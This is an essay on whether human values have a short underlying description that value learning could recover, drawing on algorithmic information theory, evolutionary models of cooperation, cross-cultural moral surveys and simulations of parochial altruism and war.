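# Whether Human Values Have a Simple Core That Value Learning Could Recover

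## The question and the terms it needs

Value learning is a family of methods by which a machine infers what people value from their choices, judgments or writing, instead of using a list its designers wrote. Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend, have proposed it as a way to give a capable machine acceptable goals. How well it can work depends partly on whether human values have a short underlying description. If they do, a machine might learn that description from a modest amount of evidence and then apply it in every situation. Otherwise, it must learn values piece by piece, from evidence that won't cover every case.

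Suppose a machine has spent years watching a village. It has seen people share food after a bad harvest, keep promises to their own disadvantage, and take revenge on those who wronged them. Then a man who owed one neighbour a sack of grain and had once broken another's arm dies, leaving a working copy of his mind on a computer. Does the copy owe the grain? May the injured man's brother take revenge on it? The villagers have never faced such a case, and nothing in the machine's record settles it. If one short rule generated all the judgments in the record, the machine can extend that rule to the copy much as the villagers would. But if the judgments were a long list of separate facts about grain, arms and brothers, the machine could have every entry right and still get the next case wrong.

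People show a machine only some of their values through what they do and say. The machine's model of a person can match those values perfectly and still be wrong about the rest. The philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls this the value generalization problem. For example, he would hate to find a scorpion in his bedroom but has never had occasion to show it. People easily infer such values in others. De Font-Reaulx is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, wouldn't want a scorpion in the bedroom either, because it threatens health and bodily safety, which nearly everyone values.

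The copy is a harder case than the scorpion because, to settle the debt, the machine must determine whether a promise binds a body, a mind or a household. In the village, those three had always occurred together.

### Learning values instead of writing them down

Designers could try to write the values in by hand, but *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) notes that manual design is prone to misspecification. In *Mammalian Value Systems*, Sarma and Hay (2016) give an everyday example: a household robot correctly works out that the family pet is nutritious, knows nothing of what the animal means to the family, and cooks it. A rule about pets would prevent that error, but it would not be enough on a farm, where, as they point out, some animals are both companions and food.

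In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) compares value learning to recognising cats in a video. Writing a formal rule for cats by hand is difficult if not impossible, so engineers train a system on examples instead. Value learning would train a system to evaluate outcomes in the same way, using people's choices or ratings as the examples.

Proposals for value learning differ in ambition. A system that only imitates people can at best match them. *What is ambitious value learning?* describes the more demanding aim of learning an explicit reward function from human behaviour. A reward function represents what an agent wants by assigning a number to each outcome or action. A machine that pursued the right function more capably than people do could make the world better for them than they could themselves. It would also encounter many more situations that no person had ever been in, where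 the value generalization problem is worst. Current technical work is mostly more modest. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses "value learning" to mean learning from human examples how well a decision accords with a value. It treats as separate the questions of which values matter to a society and how its members rank them. It reports that implementations of even this narrower task remain scarce.

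### What counts as simple

For a learner, an object is "simple" if the shortest computer program that produces it is short. The length of that program, in bits, is the object's Kolmogorov complexity. This sense is more exact than the everyday one, in which a simple value is easy to state or live by.

Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, give the example of a string of ten thousand 1s. The string is long but simple, because a program for it needs only an instruction to print 1 repeatedly and the number 10,000, which takes 14 bits to write in binary. If each digit is instead chosen by a fair coin toss, fewer than one string in a million has a program more than twenty bits shorter than the string itself, so in practice the only way to describe the string is to copy it out.

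A string can look random and still be simple. The digits of π show no obvious pattern, yet a short program can print them indefinitely. The untidy appearance of human values is therefore weak evidence that they are complex. Grünwald and Vitányi explain that no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of an arbitrary string, so there is also no general procedure for finding out. Finding a short program proves that a string is simple, but years of searching without success shows little. Similarly, someone who believes human values have a short description could in principle win the argument by producing it, while opponents have to argue about what is likely.

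The measure depends on the programming language. Changing the language changes the answer by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other. That constant hardly matters for long strings, but it could matter a great deal for human values. In a language with a built-in command for "whatever a thoughtful person would approve of", human values would take one line, but the translator for that language would have to contain a model of a thoughtful person, with all the complexity that involves. Arbital's *Complexity of value*, a reference page on AI alignment, avoids this problem by asking how much information a machine would need if it had to do right without looking at humans any further.

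A simple core of human values is a short description from which the rest of them follows, so that a learner who finds it judges new cases correctly. Arbital, which argues that no such core exists, illustrates the idea with finding out the truth, which does seem to have one. Natural selection shaped human beings to answer questions such as where the fruit trees are and which snakes are poisonous. Their descendants worked out general relativity, which resembles no problem hunter-gatherers faced. The skill carried over because finding out the truth ideally requires only a couple of principles, which are to prefer simpler hypotheses and those that fit the evidence. If values also had a simple core, a machine that judged well on problems A, B and C would probably judge well on a very different problem D. Without such a core, success on the first three is much weaker evidence about D.

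There are many possibilities between a simple core and a bare list. Suppose the coin is biased and lands heads nine times in ten. The record of its tosses then compresses to a little under half its length, and a learner who always guesses heads will be right 90 per cent of the time. But each new toss still adds information that the earlier tosses didn't contain, and the learner cannot tell which guesses will fail. Human values might similarly be regular enough for a machine to do well on ordinary cases and appear to have found the core.

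Simplicity is also different from contingency. A result is contingent if a slightly different history would have changed it. Which side of the road a country drives on is contingent, yet one bit is enough to describe it. So even if human values turned out to depend on historical accidents, they could still be simple. Their complexity would depend on how many accidents there were and whether each had a separate effect.

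### Four levels

The phrase "human values" can refer to four levels: the evolutionary process, inborn drives, acquired values and endorsed values. A short description might exist for one level and not for another. A woman who has adopted a child can illustrate all four.

Natural selection has favoured animals that help their kin. Relatives share genes, so a gene that disposes an animal to help its relatives can spread through the copies they carry, if a condition called Hamilton's rule is met. Selection tends to increase inclusive fitness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* defines this as an organism's personal fitness, meaning its expected number of offspring, plus the sum of its effects on the fitness of every other organism, each weighted by relatedness. The weight is one half for a full sibling or a child and one eighth for a full cousin. If a woman gives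 up one child of her own and her help lets her sister raise three more, her personal fitness falls by one, but her inclusive fitness rises by one half.

No animal has to do this calculation. The genome largely specifies the development of inborn drives, such as fear, rage and care for offspring, which respond to cues that used to go along with kinship. According to the same encyclopedia entry, an animal that helps whoever is nearby will mostly help relatives if relatives live close together. Birds care for the young in their nests, and cuckoos exploit this by laying their eggs there. The adoptive mother's corresponding drive is an inborn readiness to care for a small, dependent child nearby.

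Her acquired values are what she comes to want and approve of after learning and upbringing. She loves this particular child and would give up a great deal for him. He shares no recent ancestor with her, so helping him adds practically nothing to her inclusive fitness.

Her endorsed values are those she would still stand by after full information and long reflection. She might read everything about kin selection and love the child exactly as before. She might also decide that, because this bond needs no shared genes, she has reason to do more for children she has never met, or that devotion to particular people matters more than impartial concern. Reflection may not have a single end point. One participant in the discussion under *What is ambitious value learning?* suggests that people may settle on different goals depending on which convincing moral arguments they hear. If so, endorsed values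 are contingent too. Another participant hopes that this would rarely overturn what he now considers most important.

The adopted child also shows that what selection favours differs from what the organism wants. Selection favours a trait when genes for it become more common over many generations. Biologists call sterile worker ants altruists on the basis of such consequences, whatever goes on in an ant's mind. A want, by contrast, is a state of a particular animal and is directed at something. The mother wants her son to be well, not to spread her genes, even if the spread of genes explains why creatures like her have such wants.

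The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Evolution of Altruism* offers one account of how a want can differ from the reason natural selection favoured it. Where our ancestors had little friendly contact with outsiders, a fairly indiscriminate concern for others would mostly have benefited kin and people likely to return the favour, and it may have been more efficient than a drive that distinguished them from everyone else. The same concern can now move someone to send money to children in Darfur, who will never repay it. On this account the gift is a misfiring, like the taste for fat now that fast food is common, though with happier results. The entry calls such explanations largely speculative and allows that the donor's concern may come instead from moral reflection within a culture. Either way, learning where a want came from need not change it. Soares observes that people who find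 out why natural selection made sex pleasurable do not conclude that contraceptives are abhorrent.

Values can be simple at one level and complex at another. Evolution is the clearest case, since its principle fits in a few lines and its products include both the cuckoo and the adoptive mother. As an extreme example, Arbital describes a very short program that re-runs whole evolutionary histories, producing a hundred billion intelligent species, until one much like humanity appears. Specifying that species would take only about 37 more bits, so in the strict sense human values might have a very short description. A learner could not use this description, because the program would need an unrealistic amount of computing power. It would also create and discard enormous numbers of thinking beings, which Arbital treats as unacceptable in itself. For value learning, a simple core has to be one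 that a machine could find and use.

A person's acquired values may be a jumble of loyalties and tastes, but on reflection she may endorse a single principle, such as that only pleasure and suffering matter. Or reflection may make her values take longer to describe, as she notices exceptions she had never had to think about.

Much of the disagreement about whether human values are simple comes from people talking about different levels. Someone who says that values must be simple because evolution has only one criterion is talking about the process. The usual reply, that people care about friendship, beauty, justice and much else, is about acquired or endorsed values, and both statements can be true. More careful writers also address different levels. De Font-Reaulx rejects the claim that human values are irreducibly complex, while Arbital maintains that they have no simple core. But de Font-Reaulx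 treats values as psychological facts about what a person wants, which are acquired values, whereas Arbital's claim concerns what a machine would have to aim at to do right, which is closer to endorsed values. De Font-Reaulx mentions a smoker who wants cigarettes only because he wrongly believes they are harmless, and leaves open whether a machine should serve that want or the corrected version of it. His positive claim is only that many wants derive from more basic ones, as wanting a vaccination derives from wanting to avoid the flu. This makes the derived wants predictable but does not establish how many basic ones there are.

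### Why cleverness is not enough

The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom formulated in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), holds that high intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal. A machine will therefore not acquire human values merely by being highly intelligent.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He allows for some exceptions to his thesis, for instance that a very unintelligent system may be unable to hold a very complicated goal. Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence*, and begins by arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist in our universe. Both claims are about what is possible, not about which goals a given way of building machines will tend to produce. A machine could also understand human values thoroughly without sharing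 them, much as people who use contraceptives understand that sex evolved for reproduction but don't have sex in order to reproduce.

The thesis does not settle whether human values are simple. Arbital points out that even if machines can have any goal, a good machine might still be easy to build if specifying the right goal took scarcely more information than specifying a goal like making diamonds. But the thesis does mean that designers cannot count on a machine having the right goal without working to give it one. Bostrom contrasts such a machine with an intelligent alien that evolved. He would not be very surprised if the alien protected its offspring and, if it came from a social species, was loyal to its group and resented free-riders. A machine without that history need have none of these motives.

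## How natural selection produced human cooperation

Natural selection seems at first to work against some of the motives that Bostrom would expect in an evolved alien, such as loyalty to its group. An animal that shares food gives up something it could have turned into offspring, while the animal that eats the food gains. Let c be the fitness the helper loses and b the fitness the other gains, with b larger than c. *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) gives the possible outcomes when two individuals meet. If both help, each gains b − c. If only one helps, the helper loses c and the other, a defector, gains b. If both defect, neither gains anything.

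With b = 3 and c = 1, an individual whose partner helps gets 2 by helping and 3 by defecting. If the partner defects, helping gets −1 and defecting gets 0. Defecting is better by 1 either way, even though two helpers do better than two defectors. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

If 101 such individuals, 51 of them helpers, meet at random, then by Nowak's formulas the average helper gets 0.5 and the average defector 1.53. Helpers leave fewer offspring, so their share of the population shrinks until they disappear. A population of only helpers would average 2 each, but the defectors who replace them average 0, so selection leaves the population worse off.

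This result depends on the meetings being random. Natural selection can favor helping if help reaches other helpers more often than it would by chance, and biologists have worked out several ways this can happen.

### Kin, partners and reputations

Under Hamilton's rule, natural selection favours helping a relative when rb > c, where b is the gain in the relative's reproduction, c is the loss in the helper's, and r is their relatedness, the probability that the relative carries the same gene from a common ancestor. A gene for helping therefore loses c through the helper and gains, on average, rb through the relative.

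With b = 3 and c = 1, a gene for helping a full sibling loses 1 and recovers 1.5, as in the case of the woman who gave up one child for her sister's three. For a nephew, r is a quarter and the gene recovers only 0.75, less than it loses. For a cousin it recovers 0.375, and selection would favour the help only if b were more than eight times c. Nowak quotes the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, who said that he would jump into a river to save two brothers or eight cousins. At those numbers the gene only breaks even, so selection would favour the jump only if it saved at least three brothers or nine cousins.

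In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) use kin selection to explain why people morally approve of caring for offspring, helping family members and avoiding inbreeding. The drives behind these rules respond to cues of kinship, as the adoptive mother's do.

Unrelated individuals can also do well by helping each other if they meet repeatedly. *Evolution of Cooperation* recounts the biologist Robert Trivers's argument that selection may favour help to a non-relative who later returns it. Suppose that helping gives the recipient b and takes c from the helper, and that after each meeting the same two will meet again with probability w. A reciprocator helps the first time and then copies whatever the partner did last, a strategy called tit-for-tat. Two reciprocators each gain b − c at every meeting and meet 1/(1 − w) times on average, so each expects a total of (b −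 c)/(1 − w). A defector paired with a reciprocator gains b once and nothing afterwards. The reciprocator's total is larger than the defector's when w is greater than c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, the chance of meeting again must therefore be above one third for reciprocators to do better than defectors. If it is one half, reciprocators expect two meetings and a total of 4, while a defector gets 3. If it is one quarter, reciprocators expect a total of about 2.67, so defectors do better.

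The condition shows that reciprocators, once common, can hold off defectors, but it does not explain how the first reciprocator prospered, since she would have lost c to every defector she met. Kin selection may have helped reciprocity begin, because relatives would already have been helping each other. The motives that Curry and colleagues associate with reciprocity include trust, gratitude, the wish to make amends, and revenge, which repays an injury.

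People sometimes help others whom they will never meet again, and reputation may explain part of this. Suppose that helpers help everyone except people they know to be defectors, and that they know a given person's reputation with probability q. Helpers then get b − c per round. A defector gets b only from helpers who don't know his reputation, so he averages b(1 − q). Helping does better when q is greater than c/b, so the threshold in the example is again one third. If half the village knows who the defectors are, a helper averages 2 and a defector 1.5, but if only a quarter knows, the defector averages 2.25 and does better than the helper.

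Reputation works only if people agree on what earns a good one. They need to agree, for example, on whether a villager who refuses grain to a notorious cheat has behaved badly herself. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, let norms of this kind compete in a mathematical model of selection within and between groups. The norm that emerged gives a good reputation to anyone who helps a good person or refuses a bad one, and a bad reputation to anyone who does the opposite. Under this norm, the villager has done right, and a neighbour who feeds the cheat has done wrong.

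Under stern-judging, people judge an act only by whether the person helped and by the standing of the one who needed help. This is about as short a moral rule as a learner could recover, but it is short partly because people in the model can do only one thing for each other. The villagers' judgments also concern promises, injuries and brothers.

These processes can operate together. *Evidence of direct and indirect reciprocity in network-structured economic games* notes that most studies of who cooperates with whom find that kinship is an important predictor and that reciprocity and reputation are similarly important. People's cooperation networks extend well beyond their relatives.

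### Punishment

Refusing to help a cheat is a mild sanction, and in a large group it may also hurt people who did nothing wrong. If many people dig a ditch together, they can't withhold the water from a single cheat without some further measure. They can instead punish cheats directly. A cheat saves c, which is 1 in the example, so punishment removes the temptation if he expects to lose more than 1 from it. If the others catch one cheat in four, they must make each one they catch lose more than 4.

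Punishing is also a burden, so a villager who does her share of the digging but leaves the punishing to others does better than those who do both. Punishment therefore has the same free-rider problem as the digging.

The economist Herbert Gintis proposes an explanation in a comment printed with the article by Curry and colleagues. Early humans had developed lethal weapons for hunting. A group could use these weapons to punish someone who broke its rules much more easily than bare-handed apes could have done. Any man could also kill any other man while he slept, so physical strength no longer secured the top position. Gintis thinks that leaders then had to rely on persuasion, and that persuasive people left more offspring as a result. He calls this the most plausible route to human morality, though the events he reconstructs left little direct evidence.

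Gintis also writes that people take satisfaction in following the rules, feel ashamed when they break them and take offence when others do. They often punish rule-breakers at considerable personal sacrifice, with no prospect of gaining anything in return.

Punishment can sustain any rule. If the expected punishment for eating a certain fish outweighs the fish's value, everyone will leave it alone, whether or not the ban helps anyone. So the same readiness to punish that protects a shared ditch can keep a useless or harmful custom in place for generations. This complicates the search for a short description of human values, because the motive to enforce rules may be fairly uniform, but the rules themselves need not follow from anything else.

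### Groups, genes and customs

Selection between groups might also produce cooperation. In *Evolution of cooperation by multilevel selection*, Traulsen and Nowak (2006) model a population divided into groups, whose members either help or defect and interact only within their group. Individuals who do well have more offspring, who join the same group. A group that reaches its maximum size can split in two. Groups with many helpers grow faster, so they split more often. If helping gives the recipient b and takes c from the helper, selection favours helping when b/c > 1 + n/m, where n is the maximum group size and m is the number of groups.

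With b = 3 and c = 1, the number of groups must be more than half the maximum group size. That means more than 10 bands of up to 20 people, or more than 75 villages of up to 150. The simple formula also assumes that helping has only a small effect on fitness, groups rarely split and nobody moves between groups. People do move, most often to marry, which makes the condition harder to meet.

Helpers can do better than defectors across a population even when defectors do better within each group. Suppose two large groups are the same size, with 80 per cent helpers in the first and 20 per cent in the second. The average net gain in fitness is 1.4 for helpers and 2.4 for defectors in the first group, and −0.4 and 0.6 in the second. Defectors are ahead by 1 in both groups, but because most helpers live in the first group and most defectors in the second, helpers average 1.04 over the whole population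 and defectors 0.96. Biologists have long disagreed about whether this process, called group selection, is anything more than kin selection.

A supporter of group selection would say that the difference between the groups outweighed the difference within them. A supporter of inclusive fitness would instead compare how often each type has a helper as a partner, which is 68 per cent of the time for helpers and 32 per cent for defectors. The difference of 0.36 takes the place of r, because relatedness in its general sense measures how much more often helpers meet helpers than defectors do. Hamilton's rule then gives 0.36 × 3 − 1 = 0.08, which is exactly the helpers' lead.

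Supporters and critics of group selection can agree on every number and still disagree about what causes cooperation. In Traulsen and Nowak's model, offspring stay where their parents lived, which makes groupmates kin, so critics see no reason to call the process group selection as well as kin selection. Supporters reply that a method of calculating selection through kinship can be valid in every case even if kinship doesn't drive cooperation in every case. For human values, the practical question is narrower: whether groups of largely unrelated people could have stayed different enough, for long enough, for competition between them to matter.

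Selection between groups is doubtful with genes alone, since even modest migration mixes neighbouring populations. Customs can stay distinct more easily. A woman who marries into another village brings her genes with her, but she may adopt the village's rules about sharing, and her neighbours may punish her if she doesn't. Two villages can therefore exchange members for centuries and still divide a catch differently. If a village's customs help it grow faster or win wars, those customs spread. They can also spread without anyone dying, when neighbours see that they work and copy them. Researchers call this cultural group selection.

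Culture also changes the conditions under which genes compete. In Gintis's account of weapons, for example, selection favoured people who could speak well once leaders had to persuade. Curry and colleagues likewise treat human morality as a mixture of solutions provided by natural selection and rules people invented to improve on them. A learner would therefore need to allow for both, and couldn't assume that a rule found in every society came from a gene.

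### Offers in fifteen societies

If customs differ in this way, people from different societies should behave differently in the same situation. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues tested this in *In Search of Homo Economicus* (2001), using experimental games in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. In their main experiment, the ultimatum game, one player receives a sum of money, typically worth at least a day's wages, and offers part of it to a second player. If the second player accepts, they divide the money as proposed; otherwise neither gets anything. The two play only once and never learn who the other was, so neither has a reputation to protect or can expect a favour in return.

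Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer, however small, so a first player who expected this would offer almost nothing. No society fitted that prediction. Average offers ranged from 26 per cent among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to 58 per cent among the Lamalera, who hunt whales in Indonesia. University students in industrial countries usually offer between 40 and 50 per cent.

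Refusals varied too. The Machiguenga accepted nearly every low offer, while the Au and the Gnau of New Guinea often turned down offers of more than half. In those two societies, accepting a large gift creates an obligation to the giver, which seems to have made players wary of large offers in the game.

Average offers were higher in societies whose members traded more in markets and gained more in daily life from working with people outside their own families. A Lamalera family cannot hunt a whale alone, and the crews have detailed rules for dividing the catch, whereas a Machiguenga family can do most of its work without help. The age, sex and wealth of individual players predicted little. The sample was only fifteen societies, and a correlation cannot show whether markets made people generous or generous people were more likely to take up trade.

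Even so, the games show that a learner could get only limited guidance from a single rule such as "be fair." Everyone in the study had to divide a sum in the same way, but what counted as fair depended on where they lived. A machine trained on offers from Lamalera would have predicted offers twice as large as those the Machiguenga made.

### Morality as cooperation

The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry nevertheless thinks one idea unites the moral rules of all societies. In his theory, morality as cooperation, moral rules are solutions to the problems of cooperation that recur in human life. Game theory distinguishes several such problems, so he expects several kinds of moral rule.

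Curry and colleagues derive seven moral rules from the ways people benefit by cooperating. Kin selection produces duties to family. Some tasks benefit everyone if people coordinate, which produces loyalty to the group and respect for its conventions. Exchange produces reciprocity. The other four rules come from conflicts over food, territory or mates, in which both sides lose if they fight. Rivals can display their strength instead, which makes bravery a virtue, and the weaker one can give way, which makes respect for superiors a virtue. They can also divide the disputed resource, which is the basis of fairness, or leave it with whoever had it first, which is the basis of property.

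If the theory is right, people everywhere should regard all seven kinds of behaviour as morally good. The researchers tested this using the Human Relations Area Files, a large archive of anthropologists' reports. They used a sample of 60 societies chosen to represent the regions of the world, each with at least 1,200 pages of description. They collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms from these pages. Two of the researchers read every paragraph and noted whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad.

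A third reader, who did not know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 paragraphs that the first two had found relevant. The two sets of codes matched on 8,704 of 9,982 decisions. Agreement was 0.58 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. It was 0.75 for property but only 0.14 for fairness. The fairness score was low because the third reader had counted every kind of sharing, while the authors wanted only the division of something in dispute. The three readers then discussed their differences until they agreed.

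The behaviour counted as good in 961 of the 962 observations. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where people admired a man who stole openly because it showed that he feared no one. In seven other paragraphs about Chuuk, respect for property counted as good.

In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) extended the survey to 256 societies. They compiled lists of words that go with each virtue and vice, such as "clan" for family and "mediator" for fairness. A program then counted these words in 9,653 paragraphs that the archive had indexed under ethics. The table gives the percentage of societies in which each method found each rule.

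| Rule | Readers, 60 societies | Word count, same 60 | Word count, all 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 78 | 88 | 80 |
| Group | 73 | 95 | 90 |
| Reciprocity | 72 | 88 | 74 |
| Bravery | 53 | 92 | 81 |
| Respect | 58 | 92 | 84 |
| Fairness | 15 | 58 | 47 |
| Property | 90 | 85 | 78 |

The second survey adds less than its size suggests. Its word counts gave the same answer as the human readers for about 80 per cent of paragraphs. For family, however, the program marked 579 paragraphs, and the readers had found the rule in only 110 of them. Since the readers had found it in just 138 of 2,436 paragraphs, a program that always answered "no" would have been right 94 per cent of the time. On the scale from 0 to 1, agreement with the readers ran from 0.08 for fairness to 0.25 for family. (Part of the gap for bravery has another cause, because the 2024 word lists also covered generosity.)

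Word counts also cannot distinguish praise from blame, so a paragraph that called helping one's family good would get the same score as one that called it bad, as Alfano and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that the program probably overcounts to about the same degree everywhere, so the rules are about as common in the additional societies as in the first 60. This inference is reasonable, but the evidence that people approve of the seven behaviours still comes from the human readers.

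The readers found approval in 961 of 962 observations across 60 well-described societies, and no society condemned kindness to kin or approved of cowardice. Anyone who believes that moral rules vary without limit has to explain this. But the standard for approval was low, since a paragraph containing the phrase "property rights" counted as a positive judgment. The readers also found, on average, only between four and five of the seven rules in each society. They found more where the archive had more text, so some of the missing rules probably existed but went unrecorded.

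The selection of passages also limits the result. The researchers used paragraphs indexed under ethics and norms, and they also searched the archive with keywords and headings such as "Mutual Aid", which favour material about cooperation. They then coded only for the seven behaviours, so a paragraph about fasting or the correct way to bury the dead would have dropped out of the count unless it also mentioned one of them. Of the 3,460 paragraphs, 2,699 dropped out. The survey could therefore show that the seven rules are widespread, but it could not have discovered an eighth. *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* starts instead from traditional societies' own lists of acts they believed would bring divine punishment. It questions whether existing theories cover the full range of moral concerns outside the West.

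In another comment on the work of Curry and colleagues, the psychologist Paul Bloom names moral concerns that their seven types of cooperation leave out. People everywhere seem to care about what happens to a corpse. They also condemn sexual acts that affect no one else, such as a man having sex with a pig, and their outrage is not about his being a bad cooperator. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* also criticizes the theory for neglecting disgust, which rival accounts treat as the source of rules about purity.

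Curry and his co-authors answer that disgust becomes moral when it helps to solve a cooperation problem, for instance by keeping corpses from infecting the neighbours. They propose an explanation for sexual rules under each of the seven headings. For example, they suggest that bestiality is shameful because it implies that a man cannot attract a mate. They present these explanations as hypotheses for later research. Some may prove right, but with seven headings to choose from, at least one will usually fit, so explaining a known taboo this way is weak support for the theory.

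The philosopher David Wong raises the case of beauty, noting that Confucians admire a ritual greeting partly for the respect it expresses and partly for its grace. The authors agree that people value things that have nothing to do with cooperation, but say that such values aren't moral ones. This answer is consistent, but it means that the theory covers only part of human values. Curiosity would also fall outside it, since a person alone on an island can still want to know what is on the other side of the hill. A machine acting on people's behalf would need these nonmoral values too.

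Curry and colleagues propose something like a simple core for morality. They hold that people always judge behaviour by whether it promotes cooperation, and condemn a cooperative act only when it damages some larger cooperation, as when thieves loyally work together to rob a bank. If this is right, a learner could decide a new case by working out which choice would produce more cooperation.

The psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban reply that people don't judge this way. Most people think it is wrong to sacrifice one person to save five, even though the sacrifice would leave more people alive to benefit. People say they would be more willing to kill one sibling to save five siblings than one stranger to save five strangers, yet they judge the two acts equally wrong. Curry and his co-authors accept that moral judgments often fail to produce the best result. They say evolution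 equipped people with strategies that work like conditional rules, which people follow without calculating the outcome. This defends the theory as an account of where moral rules came from, but it also means that a learner given only the criterion would misjudge many cases and would have to learn the rules as well.

A value learner would also have to learn whom the rules protect. The researchers' instructions to their readers described respect for property as not stealing "from your group at least", so a society that forbade theft among its members but celebrated raids on its neighbours would have counted as respecting property. Alfano and colleagues give an example, quoting a report that the Bedouin consider stealing an enemy's cattle an exploit to be proud of. This is consistent with Curry and his co-authors' prediction that people will regard harm as morally neutral in some conflicts between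 groups, where neither side can gain from cooperating.

In *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015) asked people in five small-scale and two large-scale societies to judge wrongful acts. They found substantial evidence that people judged an act less severely when it was far away or long ago, or when a local authority approved of it. So a rule that people everywhere praise may still apply mainly to those nearby. Parochial altruism, the combination of sacrifice for one's own group with hostility to others, has its own evolutionary history.

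Finally, the seven rules conflict. Confucius taught that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, while the later Confucian Xunzi taught that a son should follow what is right rather than follow his father. Curry and colleagues had the impression that some societies put family before group and others put group before family, but their method could not measure this. If each society ranked the seven rules in a fixed order, there would be 5,040 possible rankings, and about 13 bits would be enough to specify one.

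Real societies seem less tidy. In Montenegro, according to a report quoted by Alfano and colleagues, people outside a feud badly wanted peace but also deeply respected a clan that kept seeking revenge. Earlier surveys cited by Curry and colleagues found that kin groups could legitimately take vengeance in 90 of 168 societies and had a moral duty to do so in 38. A machine therefore could not work out from the seven rules alone whether the injured man's brother may take revenge on the copy. It would also have to learn how this village weighs an injury to a brother against peace, and whether a copy is someone against whom revenge makes sense.

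### One inequality, several motives

The conditions for kin, partners, reputations and groups all have the same form. Help can spread when some fraction of b is greater than c. The fraction is r for relatives, w for partners who may meet again and q for people with known reputations. Nowak's condition for groups can take this form with m/(m + n) as the fraction. In the running example, the fraction has to exceed one third in all four cases. It measures how far the benefits of helping go back to helpers, or to copies of the genes that made them help. So much of human cooperation has a short description at the level of the evolutionary process, with punishment as an addition.

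The motives themselves are not that simple. Parental love does not fade when a child is about to emigrate for good, and gratitude does not depend on whether the benefactor is a cousin. Curry and colleagues expect different kinds of cooperation to involve distinct psychological adaptations. They also predict that a person's values in the seven areas vary independently, and they report questionnaire evidence that supports this. A learner that knows how much a woman cares about her family must therefore find out separately how much she cares about property or bravery. Seven such quantities would be a short list, but the learner also needs to know whom each motive covers and what happens when two conflict.

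The learner also cannot derive the answers from the inequality. Suppose an old man with no relatives is dying in the village, and a neighbour brings him food at night, when no one will see her. He will never repay her, and her reputation gains nothing. Every fraction in the theory is close to zero, so a machine that treated the inequality as the core of her values would predict that she will stop.

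## How natural selection produced violence and cruelty

Raiding another village is as hard to explain by natural selection as the neighbour's gift of food. A man who joins a raid may die, while the men who stay at home share whatever he wins. Even without fighting, someone who refuses to deal with outsiders can't trade with them or ask them for help after a bad harvest. Selection within the village should therefore work against both, as it works against helpers. Yet people have fought for their groups in many times and places, and those who do so are often generous to their own side.

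Choi and Bowles (2007) proposed in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* that the two parts of parochial altruism, generosity to insiders and hostility to outsiders, evolved together because each made the other advantageous.

### A simulated war

Each person in Choi and Bowles's computer simulation is either an altruist or not, and either parochial or tolerant. An altruist gives up 0.01 to produce a benefit of 0.02, which all members of the group share. In a group of 26, her own share is less than 0.001, so she would do better to stop. Tolerant people gain from peaceful meetings with tolerant members of other groups. Parochial people are hostile to outsiders and gain nothing from such meetings. Only people who are both parochial and altruistic fight, since non-altruists won't risk their lives for the group and tolerant altruists aren't hostile to outsiders.

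In *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007), Choi and Bowles outline their simulation, which begins with 20 groups of 26 people, all tolerant non-altruists. In every generation, each group meets another, peacefully or otherwise. Members then share what their altruists have produced, and those who end up with more have more children. Apart from rare mutations, a child takes each trait from one parent or the other at random, so inheritance does not keep altruism and parochialism together. Finally, a quarter of each group moves to other groups. Choi and Bowles ran this cycle for 50,000 generations.

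Suppose that one group has 60 per cent parochial altruists and 30 per cent tolerant members, while another has 20 per cent parochial altruists and 70 per cent tolerant members. When they meet, the probability of a peaceful exchange is the product of the two tolerant shares, 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so the probability of hostility is 0.79. A hostile meeting leads to war with a probability equal to the difference between the shares of parochial altruists, 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. Choi and Bowles chose this rule because evenly matched groups tend to avoid damaging fights. The stronger group, which has more parochial altruists, wins the war with probability ½ + ½ × 0.4 = 0.7, and otherwise the two sides draw. On average, a thousand such meetings would produce 210 peaceful exchanges, 474 hostile encounters without fighting, 221 victories for the stronger group and 95 draws.

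In a war, each fighter dies with probability 0.14. The stronger group has about 16 fighters and can expect to lose two, while the weaker group has five and can expect to lose one at most. If the stronger group wins, each remaining member of the losing group then dies with a probability of 2.5 times the difference in fighters. Here that is 2.5 × 0.4 = 1, so nobody survives. The winners' children take over the empty site.

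Neither altruism nor parochialism can spread by itself. Without altruists, nobody fights, so parochial people give up the gains from peaceful meetings and win nothing in return. Altruists never go to war if nobody is parochial, and a generous group can't grow faster than its neighbours, as it could in Traulsen and Nowak's model of group selection, because the simulation holds group size fixed. Once both traits are present, some groups have enough fighters to destroy others and settle their land.

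The simulated population spends most of its time in one of two conditions, and altruism is common only in the warlike one. In the peaceful condition, about 15 per cent of people are altruists, about 15 per cent are parochial, and only 4 per cent are both. About 24 per cent of meetings between groups are hostile. In the warlike condition, both traits reach about 85 per cent, two thirds of people are parochial altruists, and three quarters of meetings are hostile. Chance occasionally moves the population from one condition to the other, sometimes in fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years.

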